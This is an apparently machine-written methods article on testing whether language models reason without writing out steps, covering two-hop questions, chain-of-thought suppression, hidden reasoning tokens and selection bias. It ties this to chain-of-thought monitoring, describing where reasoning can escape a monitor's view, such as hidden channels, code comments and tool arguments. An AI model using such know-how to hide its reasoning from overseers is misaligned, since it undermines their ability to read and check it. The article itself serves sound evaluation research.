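# Pitfalls in measuring how well language models reason without writing out their steps

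## What an immediate-answer test is meant to show

An immediate-answer test measures how much a large language model can work out without writing anything down. The tester asks a question that seems to need more than one step, requires the model to answer straight away, and scores the answer. Researchers also call this a no-CoT test, because the model answers without a chain-of-thought (CoT), the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They usually take a correct answer as a sign of latent reasoning, meaning that the network computed an intermediate result internally and used it without writing it down. This inference rests on conditions that testers cannot always check.

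### What happens between question and answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or groups of digits. In each run, called a forward pass, the network processes all the text so far and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The software around the network picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A one-token answer therefore takes one forward pass, and a 300-token reply takes 300.

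The computation in a single pass has a fixed length. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process their input through a stack of layers in order. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so anything it works out before its next token has to fit into those 32. Writing out steps loosens this limit, because the next pass starts again at the first layer with any intermediate result the model has written as input. If the model writes fifty tokens of steps, it runs fifty passes in a row, or 1,600 layers, before the pass that produces the answer.

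In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) identify depth as the main limit on what a model can do without writing out its steps. They cite a theoretical result that a transformer of constant depth cannot solve inherently serial problems, in which the number of steps that must be done in sequence grows with the size of the input. They also cite experiments in which networks with fewer than some minimum number of layers fail a multi-hop task.

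Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain-of-thought before answering, often in a separate channel that users may not see. These models perform well largely because of this chain-of-thought, which an immediate-answer test tries to prevent.

Interest in what models can do without writing out their steps comes mostly from people who want to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning. A monitor that reads the text misses whatever the network does silently, so Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ask whether models need to write their reasoning out or can do as well by opaque internal computation. For the same reason, *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure how long a chain of computation in a system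 can run without passing through anything a person could read.

### Two-hop questions and arithmetic

The most common test item combines two facts. In one example, the model must complete a sentence with the name of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Someone working it out would first recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the 1984 Games.

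Researchers call each fact a hop and a question that requires two of them a two-hop question. Scarlett Johansson is the head entity, which the question names. The year 1984 is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The United States is the answer entity. If e1 is the head entity, f gives a person's birth year, and g gives the host country of that year's Summer Games, then the bridge is e2 = f(e1) and the answer is e3 = g(f(e1)).

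To answer immediately, the network has to make two lookups in a fixed order within a single pass. Balesni and colleagues explain that this is hard because transformers seem to store a fact in a few neighbouring layers, and the signal crosses each layer only once. Suppose the network retrieves Johansson's birth year at layer 20 but stores the hosts of the Olympics at layer 10. By the time 1984 is available, the signal has already passed layer 10. If facts were stored in random layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, and probably more, since a network may store the same fact in several places. So if a model has both facts and still scores far below 50%, placement alone cannot explain the score. A written chain-of-thought removes the difficulty because the model writes "1984", and the next pass looks up the host from the first layer onward.

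Arithmetic is the other common test. The tester might ask for twice the sum of 699 and 10, and the model has to produce 1418 without writing 709. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) treats both such sums and factual questions as cases of g(f(x)). Testers like arithmetic because they can generate unlimited new problems without needing facts about the world. Harder versions use word problems from school mathematics competitions.

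Some questions mix recall and arithmetic. In January 2023 Leo Gao, a researcher who doubted that models would learn to combine facts silently, posted a question on the prediction market Manifold asking whether a model could, by 2026 and with no chain-of-thought, add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, found that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. The question is easier than it looks, because the network can look up the two numbers in parallel and then only has to add them. Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead. The model can't look up the element until it has the sum. Opus 4.5 failed all 128 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded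 80% of the time with some help from the prompt and 20% without. On larger sets of questions, Greenblatt also found that models were better at adding several facts than at chaining the same number of them.

### Counting only what the model knows

A model that does not know Johansson's birth year will fail the Olympics question for a reason that has nothing to do with reasoning. Testers therefore also ask the two single-fact questions (when was she born, and who hosted the 1984 Games) and look at the two-hop questions for which the model got both right. Two measures are in use:

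compositionality gap = (both facts right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both facts right)

latent composability = (both facts right, two-hop answer right at once) ÷ (both facts right)

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. SOCRATES, a dataset of two-hop questions chosen to keep out statistical cues, comes with a measure called latent composability.

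Suppose a model is asked 100 two-hop questions. It knows both facts for 60 of them, and it immediately answers 24 of those 60 correctly. Its latent composability is 24/60, or 40%, and its compositionality gap is 36/60, or 60%. Dividing by all 100 questions would give a gap of 36%, so a paper's choice of denominator matters. Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap as a "proportion of examples", which could be read either way, but in their results they divide by the number of examples where the model solves every hop. If the model also answers 5 of the other 40 questions correctly, neither ratio counts those answers. They are still worth examining, because either the model got a single-fact question wrong that it could normally answer, or it reached the two-hop answer by a route that did not need both facts.

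The compositionality gap and latent composability add up to 100% only if the model answered immediately in both measurements. Khandelwal and Pavlick also computed the gap for reasoning models that could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning. It was 18% for o4-mini, against 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation without reasoning training, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. These are valid compositionality gaps, but subtracting 18% from 100% does not give o4-mini's latent composability, because o4-mini could write out the bridge.

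For models that answered at once, they found that the gap shrinks with model size and then levels off. Across four tasks of 100 examples each, it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% in the largest (405 billion), with no improvement between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned version of the largest. The kind of question mattered at least as much as size, so a model has no single level of latent composability. Across their full set of tasks, one 3-billion-parameter model failed to compose between 20% and 100% of the pairs it knew, depending on the task. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes the failures in later studies as unstable across domains and settings.

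A more recent dataset by Greenblatt chains facts such as atomic numbers, ages at death, Nobel and Oscar winners, and the order in which US states joined the union. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% on three hops, and every model was at or near chance on four. These are raw accuracies, but Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, so for a model like that, raw accuracy is almost the same as latent composability.

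### The premises behind the inference

Getting from "it answered correctly at once" to "it reasoned internally" takes six premises.

1. The model wrote no steps. Greenblatt counts any text before the answer as a failure, apart from stock openers such as "answer:". That is easy to enforce when the whole reply is visible. Gemini 3 Pro, however, has no switch that turns its reasoning off, and Greenblatt put the chance that unseen reasoning had greatly inflated its scores at a bit under 10%.

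2. The scored answers are a fair sample. Testers sometimes discard replies in which the model reasoned despite the instructions. If a model does that mostly on hard questions, the questions left over are the easy ones, and the score rises for no good reason.

3. The format neither added nor removed ability. A prompt may include solved examples, repeat the question, or place meaningless text before the answer. When Greenblatt had the numbers from 1 to 300 follow the question, Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy went from 46% to 60%. The model did not choose those numbers, so they carry no reasoning in the way a chain-of-thought does, but they do give the network more positions at which to compute.

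4. The model had not stored the answer. Somewhere in its training data there may be a trivia page that names Johansson and the Los Angeles Games together. Balesni and colleagues note that filtering documents at the scale of a training corpus is so difficult that nobody can say for certain how much memorization contributes. Storage can also cover half of a question. The phrase "17th US president" is so common that a model may turn it directly into Andrew Johnson, and a question about the day of the month on which the 17th president was born then has one hop in practice. Greenblatt tried to keep such phrases out.

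5. The model could not guess the answer from part of the question. A question may have so few plausible answers, or one so much likelier than the rest, that the head entity hardly matters. Greenblatt built his templates so that always giving the commonest answer would score below 5%.

6. The test's facts resemble the facts that models normally learn. The cleanest defence against stored answers is to invent facts and teach them to the model, as Balesni and colleagues did. But a model may not be able to use a fact learned that way as freely as one it met in many contexts. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that models failed to combine facts in one pass even when they answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly. Training on combined facts helped with new questions about the same individuals, and never with individuals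 who had not appeared in such training.

Balesni and colleagues call a right answer a spurious success if the model did not do the reasoning under test, and a wrong answer a spurious failure if the model could have done it. Hidden steps, stored answers and lucky guesses produce spurious successes, while invented facts tend to produce spurious failures. Selection and format can raise or lower a score.

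A model can answer the Olympics question correctly without two-hop reasoning. The United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country, so a model that ignored Scarlett Johansson and named the most frequent host would be right. The tester would record a two-hop success even though the model never used the bridge entity.

Greenblatt's set of questions that ask for the sum of two facts produced a spurious failure. With a plain prompt and no solved examples, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% of them right. When he repeated the question five times before the model had to answer, it got 84.7%. He does not know why repetition helps. It arguably supplies extra computation, which would make 64.7% the right figure for a question asked once. But someone who ran only the plain version and concluded that Opus 4.5 could not silently work out the sums it missed would have been wrong about more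 than half of them.

The two errors have different consequences for someone who relies on reading a model's reasoning. Spurious successes make models look better at silent reasoning than they are, which would probably lead to unnecessary distrust of written reasoning as a safeguard. Spurious failures are more dangerous because they can make that safeguard look more reliable than it is. Balesni and colleagues found that models taught two invented facts separately could not combine them in an immediate answer. Taken alone, that result would suggest that models have to write such steps down, where a monitor can read them. But the same models could combine an invented fact with one they had learned in ordinary training.

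## Stopping a model from writing its reasoning

An immediate-answer test works only if the model writes no steps before its answer. It can write steps in a separate reasoning channel, in the visible reply before the answer, or in tokens that the company running the model never shows. Each of the usual ways to suppress reasoning blocks only some of these places. Several published "no-thinking" scores come from models that wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

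### What counts as a reply without steps

*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reply can contain reasoning even when the reasoning setting is off, the thinking block is missing, or the reply is short, though researchers often take these as signs that it doesn't. A model with the setting off may still explain itself in ordinary prose, and one short equation may be the only step a question needs. Lei, Lin and colleagues instead split the reply into the final answer and any readable text before it. They count a reply as answer-only if the answer is in the requested format and there is no other substantive text before or after it.

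The Empty-Thinking Rate is the share of answer-only replies. Because it counts a stock opener and a full derivation as the same failure, Lei and colleagues add two measures of the text before the answer. Question–Pre-answer Relevance is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the question and the pre-answer text, or 0 if the model wrote nothing before its answer. For the Explicit Inference Rate, GPT-5.5 judges whether the pre-answer text contains at least one inferential step, such as a calculation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. GPT-5.5 sees the question but isn't told which model wrote the text or whether the answer was right.

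If the question is 42 + 79, the reply "121" is answer-only. "The correct answer is 121" is not answer-only but contains no inference, while "40 + 70 is 110 and 2 + 9 is 11, so 121" does. Relevance is the weakest of the three measures, since in one logged reply the words "The correct answer is:" scored 0.31 for relevance to a question about US military spending. The inference judgments look reliable. Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with GPT-5.5 98.8% of the time on average, and a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave nearly the same rates.

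Two-hop questions still call for the strict measure. GPT-5.5's instructions class a relevant fact as non-inferential if the model states it and draws nothing from it. But a model that writes "She was born in 1984" before it names the United States has written down the bridge entity, and the next forward pass can read it. Greenblatt's rule against anything beyond a stock opener catches this case, but the Explicit Inference Rate might miss it.

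### Switching the reasoning setting off

A hybrid reasoning model can run in two modes with the same weights. In thinking mode, it writes its chain-of-thought in a marked block before replying, and in no-think mode the block stays empty. No-think mode doesn't limit what the model writes in its reply, so the model can still write out its reasoning there.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B, which can switch its thinking mode on or off, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, Qwen3-8B scored 63% in thinking mode, with replies averaging 11,395 tokens. In no-think mode it scored 24%, and its replies still averaged 4,062 tokens. The older model scored 7% and averaged 1,729 tokens. On MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition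 problems, Qwen3-8B's no-think replies contained 646 words such as "wait" and "hmm", while the older model's contained none. A judge model found reasoning outside the empty thinking block in 92% to 100% of no-think replies across three sizes of Qwen3 and three test sets.

Wang and colleagues label these replies "implicit reasoning". The name is confusing because the steps are there to read, unlike in latent reasoning. The 24% is a score for a shorter written chain-of-thought, so it is very weak evidence of what Qwen3-8B can do in a single pass. The model may not have broken any rule by writing steps, since the sample prompt in the paper asks it to "reason step by step". Counting words like "wait" also misses reasoning written without them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never used such a word, yet its replies on MATH500 averaged 703 tokens and were presumably worked solutions with no backtracking.

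Training seems to cause the overlap between modes. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a base model on 80,000 direct solutions and another on 80,000 examples that mixed direct solutions with long chains of thought. The first model wrote 430 tokens per reply on MATH500 and scored 53%. The mixed model, in no-think mode, wrote 2,971 tokens and scored 77%. A better training recipe cut a hybrid model's no-think replies from 1,085 to 585 tokens. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) gives each mode its own feed-forward layers, which makes the no-think replies shorter and less reflective. Developers want brevity because long replies cost money. But even the model trained only on direct solutions wrote several hundred tokens per problem, so a hybrid model with perfectly separate modes could still fail an immediate-answer test on every question.

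How much a model writes depends heavily on the kind of answer the question calls for. Lei and colleagues ran six models (three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) with the reasoning setting off or at its lowest, and in this condition they did not tell the models to be brief. The questions came from two yes/no sets, two multiple-choice sets and two sets of open-ended mathematics problems. On yes/no questions, most of the models replied with only the answer 80% to 100% of the time. On multiple choice, the rate ranged from near zero to 95%, depending on the model. On the open-ended problems, it was close to zero for every model, and 99.7% of the replies contained explicit inference.

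Difficulty alone does not explain this pattern. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, either as yes/no questions about a proposed answer or as open questions asking for the number. With its reasoning setting off, Qwen3-32B gave answer-only replies to 10.5% of the multiple-choice originals, 62.5% of the yes/no versions and none of the open versions. Its accuracy on the yes/no versions was almost the same as on the originals. Answer-only replies also varied by subject, making up 95.5% of the same model's replies to multiple-choice exam questions in the humanities and 36.4% in science and mathematics. Turning reasoning off works best on questions where written steps help least, so an easy question set is a poor test of whether the setting works.

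The boundary between the modes can also move from one version of a model to the next. Developers sometimes train a hybrid model further with thinking off and then report a higher no-think score. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied such gains in three small models on 120 competition problems. They averaged the network's internal activations in each mode and subtracted the no-think average from the thinking average to get a direction towards thinking. Adding this direction to the original models during no-think replies, without any training, reproduced 92% to 110% of the best accuracy gain from training. In nine trained versions that had improved while drifting in that direction, reversing the drift removed 54.5% of the gain on average. By their full estimate, between 42% and 79% of each gain depended on the drift. The trained models also used more words typical of thinking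 mode in their visible replies. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that training in no-think mode partly shifts the boundary between the modes. If a developer reports that a new version reasons better with thinking off, the new version may just be writing more of its reasoning in the reply.

### Filling in the thinking block beforehand

Some reasoning models have no setting to turn thinking off, but a tester can open and close the thinking block for them, leaving it empty or inserting a short statement that thinking is finished. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) introduced this technique, called NoThinking, to save tokens, and found that several short attempts at a problem could match or beat one long one. The model could still write out its steps in the visible reply, which did not matter for saving tokens but does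 matter when testing reasoning without written steps.

In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models started reasoning again after a closed block that held only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." They tested two models trained by reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies, and the researchers checked the doubtful ones by hand. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

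| Test set | Questions | QwQ-32B resumed | Qwen3-32B resumed | R1-distilled 14B resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 26% | 2% | 6% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 76% | 17% | 51% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 93% | 60% | 87% |

Every model went back to reasoning more often as the problems got harder. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) reports that models trained by imitation consistently follow instructions to be concise, while those trained by reinforcement learning often do not. The counts above do not fit that pattern, since the imitation-trained model resumed reasoning far more often than Qwen3-32B on all three sets.

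These shares probably undercount the responses that contain written steps. Zhu and colleagues looked for signs of renewed deliberation, such as backtracking and checking, so a derivation without those signs could be counted as "no-thinking". Their prompt told the model to put its final answer immediately after the phrase "The final answer is" but did not forbid text before that phrase.

They also found that when a model went on to reason anyway, it had assigned lower probability to the sentence about having finished thinking. Perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, was between 19% and 42% higher in those cases. Limiting the network's attention to the question while it wrote sometimes stopped the explicit reasoning, but accuracy on difficult problems fell. The reasoning that appeared despite the suppression was often useful. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025), a paper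 on training models to reason less, builds on the same behaviour, with models expected to give short answers to easy questions and longer ones to hard questions after a prefix that suppresses thinking.

### Asking for the answer alone

The simplest method is to tell the model to answer without reasoning. In their strictest wording, Lei and colleagues added "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" to the prompt, with the reasoning setting still off. The share of replies containing explicit inference fell from 5% to 0.1% on yes/no questions, from 46% to 5% on multiple choice, and from 99.7% to 62% on open-ended mathematics. Across the five models whose reasoning they could switch off fully, the share of answer-only replies to open-ended problems rose from almost zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

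The averages don't show the sharp split between models, which is clearest on the school word problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH.

| Model | GSM8K: answer-only replies | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | MATH: answer-only replies | MATH: change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
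| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | +11.0 | 0% | +12.6 |

Here the change in accuracy is measured between no instruction and the strict instruction. The models that kept their scores had not followed the instruction. Qwen3-235B got 96% of the word problems right after being told not to reason, but it wrote out its reasoning in nearly all of them. Qwen3-32B mostly obeyed, and its accuracy dropped from 93% to 44%. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put Qwen3-235B far above Qwen3-32B at silent arithmetic without evidence. Lei and colleagues describe the lost accuracy as a drawback of compliance. For an immediate-answer test, the lower score is closer to what the test is meant to measure.

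GPT-5.4 complied almost perfectly, so an instruction alone can be enough for some models. Testers still have to read the replies, because neither a model's size nor its family predicts whether it will comply. Three Qwen3 models gave answer-only replies to 0%, 93% and 0.5% of the same problems.

Claude models have been less compliant in at least one setting. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested whether meaningless text before the answer helps models that are not allowed to write out their steps. They turned the reasoning setting off, and their prompt demanded "just the number" and ruled out any explanation or reasoning. When the models had to write out counting numbers before answering, roughly 60% of Opus 4.5's outputs and 90% of Opus 4.6's still contained explicit reasoning. Asking for text before the answer may have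 made this more likely by giving the models a natural place to reason. Baherwani and colleagues discarded the outputs that contained reasoning, a step that can inflate a score.

In coding and tool-use tests, a model can also write its reasoning in a comment above a function or in a free-text argument of a tool call. If that text comes before the scored value, later forward passes can use it just as they would use reasoning written in prose. A checker that searches for explanations in English might classify a reply made up entirely of code as answer-only. Lei and colleagues did not test code or tool use, so their failure rates do not carry over to these tasks. A rigid format, such as a tool call whose only argument is a number, can prevent some of this, but a model can write a chain of thought in any field that accepts free text.

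### Blanks and bare examples

In a fill-in-the-blank task, the tester gives the model a sentence with its last word missing, as in the Olympics question about Scarlett Johansson. This suits a base model, which is trained only to continue text, because the most likely continuation is the missing word. The tester reads only the first few tokens. The model can still write something else first, such as "the same country that...", and if the tester accepts an answer anywhere in the continuation, those extra words can serve as reasoning steps.

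Chat models handle an unfinished sentence differently, because it sits in the user's message and the model starts its own reply. Lei and colleagues tested the phrase "The answer is" in both positions. When they put it at the end of the user's message, Qwen3-32B wrote extra text in every reply to the GSM8K problems and scored 93.6%, against 93.4% without the phrase. When they put it at the start of the model's reply, accuracy on open-ended problems fell to 34%. The two figures cover different samples of questions, the second including MATH, but a gap that large comes mainly from the position of the phrase.

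A few-shot prompt with bare answers shows the model the format instead of describing it. Baherwani and colleagues' main set-up places ten solved problems before the test question, each with a number and no working. The examples make a one-number reply likely, but they don't prevent the model from writing more. With ten such examples, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right. When Baherwani and colleagues also inserted a list of animal names before the answer, the model abandoned the short format and produced very long outputs, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. Even a mixture with only a quarter animal names led to outputs so long that their server timed out. Accuracy is misleading in such cases because it counts failures of format as failures of arithmetic.

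### Starting the reply for the model

A prefill is text that the tester places at the start of the model's reply. If the reply already begins with "Answer:", the model cannot write any steps before that word, and the most natural next token is the answer. When Baherwani and colleagues used this method on Opus 4.5, the share of outputs with explicit reasoning fell from about 60% to under 1%. Lei and colleagues' strict instruction was less dependable. It removed explicit inference from all of Qwen3-235B's replies to yes/no questions, but left it in 98.9% of replies to open-ended problems.

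The model can still write more after the prefill. In one version, Lei and colleagues began each reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and tested the three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 5,687 questions each. About 69% of the replies contained only an answer. In others, the model gave an answer and then explained it, and sometimes changed the answer. For example, Qwen3-235B answered yes when asked whether a certain crab could stretch out on a king-sized mattress, then compared the sizes and corrected its answer to no. Lei and colleagues score only the first answer, so later explanations and corrections don't affect the score. Qwen3-4B went on to explain its answer to almost every open-ended problem, and only 18.6% of its first answers were correct.

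A model can still write its steps inside the answer box. On one word problem, Qwen3-235B filled the box with "170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160". A scorer that takes the last number in the box would wrongly count this as arithmetic done without written steps. The tester can prevent this by accepting only a bare number, or by cutting the reply off after as many tokens as the longest correct answer needs. Testers who prefill the reply with "Answer:" need to take the same precaution.

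Prefilling can also cause failures unrelated to reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash left the first answer box empty, unclosed or unreadable in 1,854 of its 5,687 replies, and each of these counted as wrong. Its accuracy on yes/no questions was 56%, only slightly above chance. But about 28% of its replies to those questions had no usable first answer, and it was right in about 77% of the rest. Formatting failures therefore account for much of the apparent loss of ability.

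Across all four models, accuracy on open-ended problems fell from 84% with only the reasoning setting turned off to 33% with the prefill. Nearly all the replies behind the 84% contained written working, so most of this drop may come from losing that working rather than from the prefill damaging the model. The comparison is also rough because Lei and colleagues used a different version of DeepSeek for the prefilled runs and ran Qwen3-235B on their own machines instead of through a commercial interface.

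Testers can prefill any model whose weights they can download and run. Whether they can prefill a model through a commercial interface depends on the provider. Baherwani and colleagues could prefill Opus 4.5, but the interfaces of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 did not permit it. Lei and colleagues used DeepSeek's interface for continuing an unfinished reply. They left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash out of their prefilled runs because they could not confirm that either interface would continue a reply. Baherwani and colleagues, however, did not list Gemini 3 Flash among the models that could not be prefilled. They reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

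For a model that neither study covers, the tester can check whether prefilling works by prefilling half a sentence with an unusual ending in mind and seeing whether the reply continues from the exact word where it stopped. An interface may accept the text without an error but treat it as a finished message, so the model starts over and the prefill doesn't control its reply. Losing prefilling matters most for models that ignore instructions not to write out their reasoning. The lowest rate of explicit reasoning that Baherwani and colleagues report for Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, in any set-up, is 68%.

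### Tokens the provider does not show

Everything so far assumes that the tester can read all the text the model produces. Some providers run the reasoning in a hidden channel and return only the reply, sometimes with a summary. If that channel stays active, a model that replies with just "168" may have written hundreds of tokens of reasoning first. The names of the settings can hint at whether the channel is off. GPT-5.4 has a reasoning level called "none", while the lowest level that Lei and colleagues used for Gemini 3 Flash is "minimal", which they treat as nearly off.

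None of Gemini 3 Flash's replies counted as answer-only, even on yes/no questions, perhaps because Lei and colleagues treat a provider's own signals of reasoning as a violation, including signals that contain no readable text. When they told the model to answer without reasoning, its accuracy rose by 11 points on GSM8K and 22 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Either hidden reasoning or better formatting could explain the rise. About 13% of the model's replies across all conditions had no readable boxed answer, and the stricter instruction may have fixed some of these.

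An outsider can check for hidden reasoning by looking at the number of output tokens billed. If a provider counts hidden tokens as output, a one-word answer billed as 400 tokens indicates hidden reasoning. It helps to compare the count with a baseline, such as the count for a request to repeat a single word, because the formatting around a reply may use a few tokens. A low count is weaker evidence than a high one because it relies on the provider's accounting, which the outsider cannot inspect.

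Response time gives a separate check for hidden reasoning, since each token takes time to produce. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, 300 hidden tokens would add three seconds to a one-word answer, and a tester who repeats the request a few dozen times would notice. Ten hidden tokens, enough to write down a bridge entity, would add only a tenth of a second, which is easy to miss amid ordinary variation in network delay and server load. Timing can therefore rule out long hidden reasoning more convincingly than the short notes that would spoil a two-hop test.

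Even when a setting's intended effect is documented, the system behind a model's name may differ between hosts. Baherwani and colleagues got 90.6% on four-digit multiplication from Qwen3.5-397B when they ran it themselves and 99.3% on the same problems through OpenRouter. They attribute the gap to how the provider serves the model. Someone who tested the model only through OpenRouter would not have seen this difference.

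A more aggressive option is to try to decode the hidden reasoning, which some commercial interfaces return in encrypted form so that the user can send it back in a later request. Lei and colleagues cite work by Alexander Panfilov and others, who passed these encrypted blocks to a weaker model from the same provider and recovered readable text. This method works only if the provider returns the encrypted reasoning.

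Testers can be sure that a model wrote no reasoning only if they run it themselves, with their own software recording every token it produces. But on Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic problems, the four highest scores without filler text all came from closed models. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 99.8%, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.2 and 61.7% for Opus 4.6, and none of those three allowed a prefill. GPT-5.5 may have become much better at arithmetic in a single pass. It may also have reasoned in text the researchers couldn't see, or in visible replies that they discarded. Someone with access only to the commercial interface can't be sure which of these happened.

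## Which answers are counted

Discarding replies that contain written steps raises a model's score even though the model is no better. Testers may discard them because the answers no longer show what the model could have done at once. But models write steps more often when the question is hard, as both Baherwani and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues saw, so the remaining questions are easier. This is a selection effect, because the counted answers differ systematically from the discarded ones.

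### How discarding replies raises a score

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. If the model always answered without writing out steps, it would get 90% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones right, or 55% overall. But in the test it writes out steps on 10% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones, and the tester drops those replies.

| Questions | Asked | Right if always answered at once | Dropped | Kept | Right among kept |
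|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 450 | 50 | 450 | 405 |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 450 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 550 (55%) | 500 | 500 | 415 (83%) |

The tester reports 83% for a model whose true immediate accuracy is 55%. All 415 of those answers were immediate and correct, but easy questions now make up 90% of the test instead of half. The size of the error is

inflation = share dropped × (accuracy on kept questions − accuracy the model would have had on dropped questions)

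If the model had answered the dropped questions without writing steps, it would have got 45 of the easy ones and 90 of the hard ones right. That is 135 out of 500, or 27%, so dropping them inflates the score by 0.5 × (83 − 27) = 28 points. If the model had written steps on half of the easy questions and half of the hard ones, the score would have stayed at about 55% even with 500 replies dropped. Dropping only 2% of replies can't inflate the score by more than 2 points, whichever questions are dropped.

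Selection can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a weaker model would answer 80% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly, or 45% overall, and writes out steps as often as the first model. Its reported score would be 365 out of 500, or 73%. A stronger model that always followed the instruction would score its true 55% and appear 18 points worse.

The tester can't calculate the inflation, because it depends on answers the model never gave, but can put limits on the true score. The score is 41.5% (415 out of 1,000) if every dropped reply counts as wrong, and 91.5% (915) if every one counts as right. The gap between these limits always equals the share of replies dropped, so asking more questions doesn't narrow it. The tester can narrow it by assuming the model would have done no better on the dropped questions than on the kept ones, which is likely when it writes steps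 mainly on hard questions. Under that assumption, the true score is at most 83%.

A claim that the model can answer a good share of these questions silently should rest on the lower bound, while a claim that it can't, and that its written reasoning is therefore worth monitoring, should rest on the upper bound.

### Claude Opus on nested arithmetic

Baherwani and colleagues had this problem when they tested models on 1,000 arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations each. When the Claude models had to write out the numbers from 1 to 100 before answering, most replies contained steps, and the researchers scored only the replies without steps. In an appendix, they compare this with preventing the steps, either by doubling the number of solved examples in the prompt or by prefilling the reply. The last column below is not from their paper. It shows the scores with every dropped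 reply counted first as wrong and then as right.

| Model | Set-up | Replies with steps | Score on the rest | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Model writes 1 to 100 | 61.1% | 67.4% | 26.2–87.3% |
| Opus 4.5 | Twice as many examples | 0.2% | 58.3% | 58.2–58.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Prefilled reply | 0.3% | 57.0% | 56.8–57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Model writes 1 to 100 | 90.4% | 90.7% | 8.7–99.1% |
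| Opus 4.6 | Twice as many examples | 68.2% | 80.8% | 25.7–93.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | Prefilled reply | not possible | – | – |

Once almost no replies were missing, Opus 4.5's score fell from 67.4% to 57 or 58%. The agreement between the two clean set-ups is reassuring because a prefill can itself damage answers. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports 58.7% for the same model on similar problems, also with numbers up to 100 and a prefilled "Answer:".

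Opus 4.5 also wrote the numbers itself in the first set-up, whereas the researchers supplied them in the prefilled run. This probably explains little of the ten-point gap, because when the filler was the word "pause" repeated, the model scored 53.5% if it wrote the words and 52.5% if the researchers did. Selection probably accounts for most of the gap. If the prefill left the model's ability unchanged, Opus 4.5 would have immediately answered about half of the discarded problems correctly, compared with two thirds of the ones that Baherwani and colleagues kept.

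An inflation of ten points is large compared with the effect being measured. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% without filler. The prefilled run shows a gain of 11 points from counting to 100, while the run with discarded replies would have shown a gain of 22.

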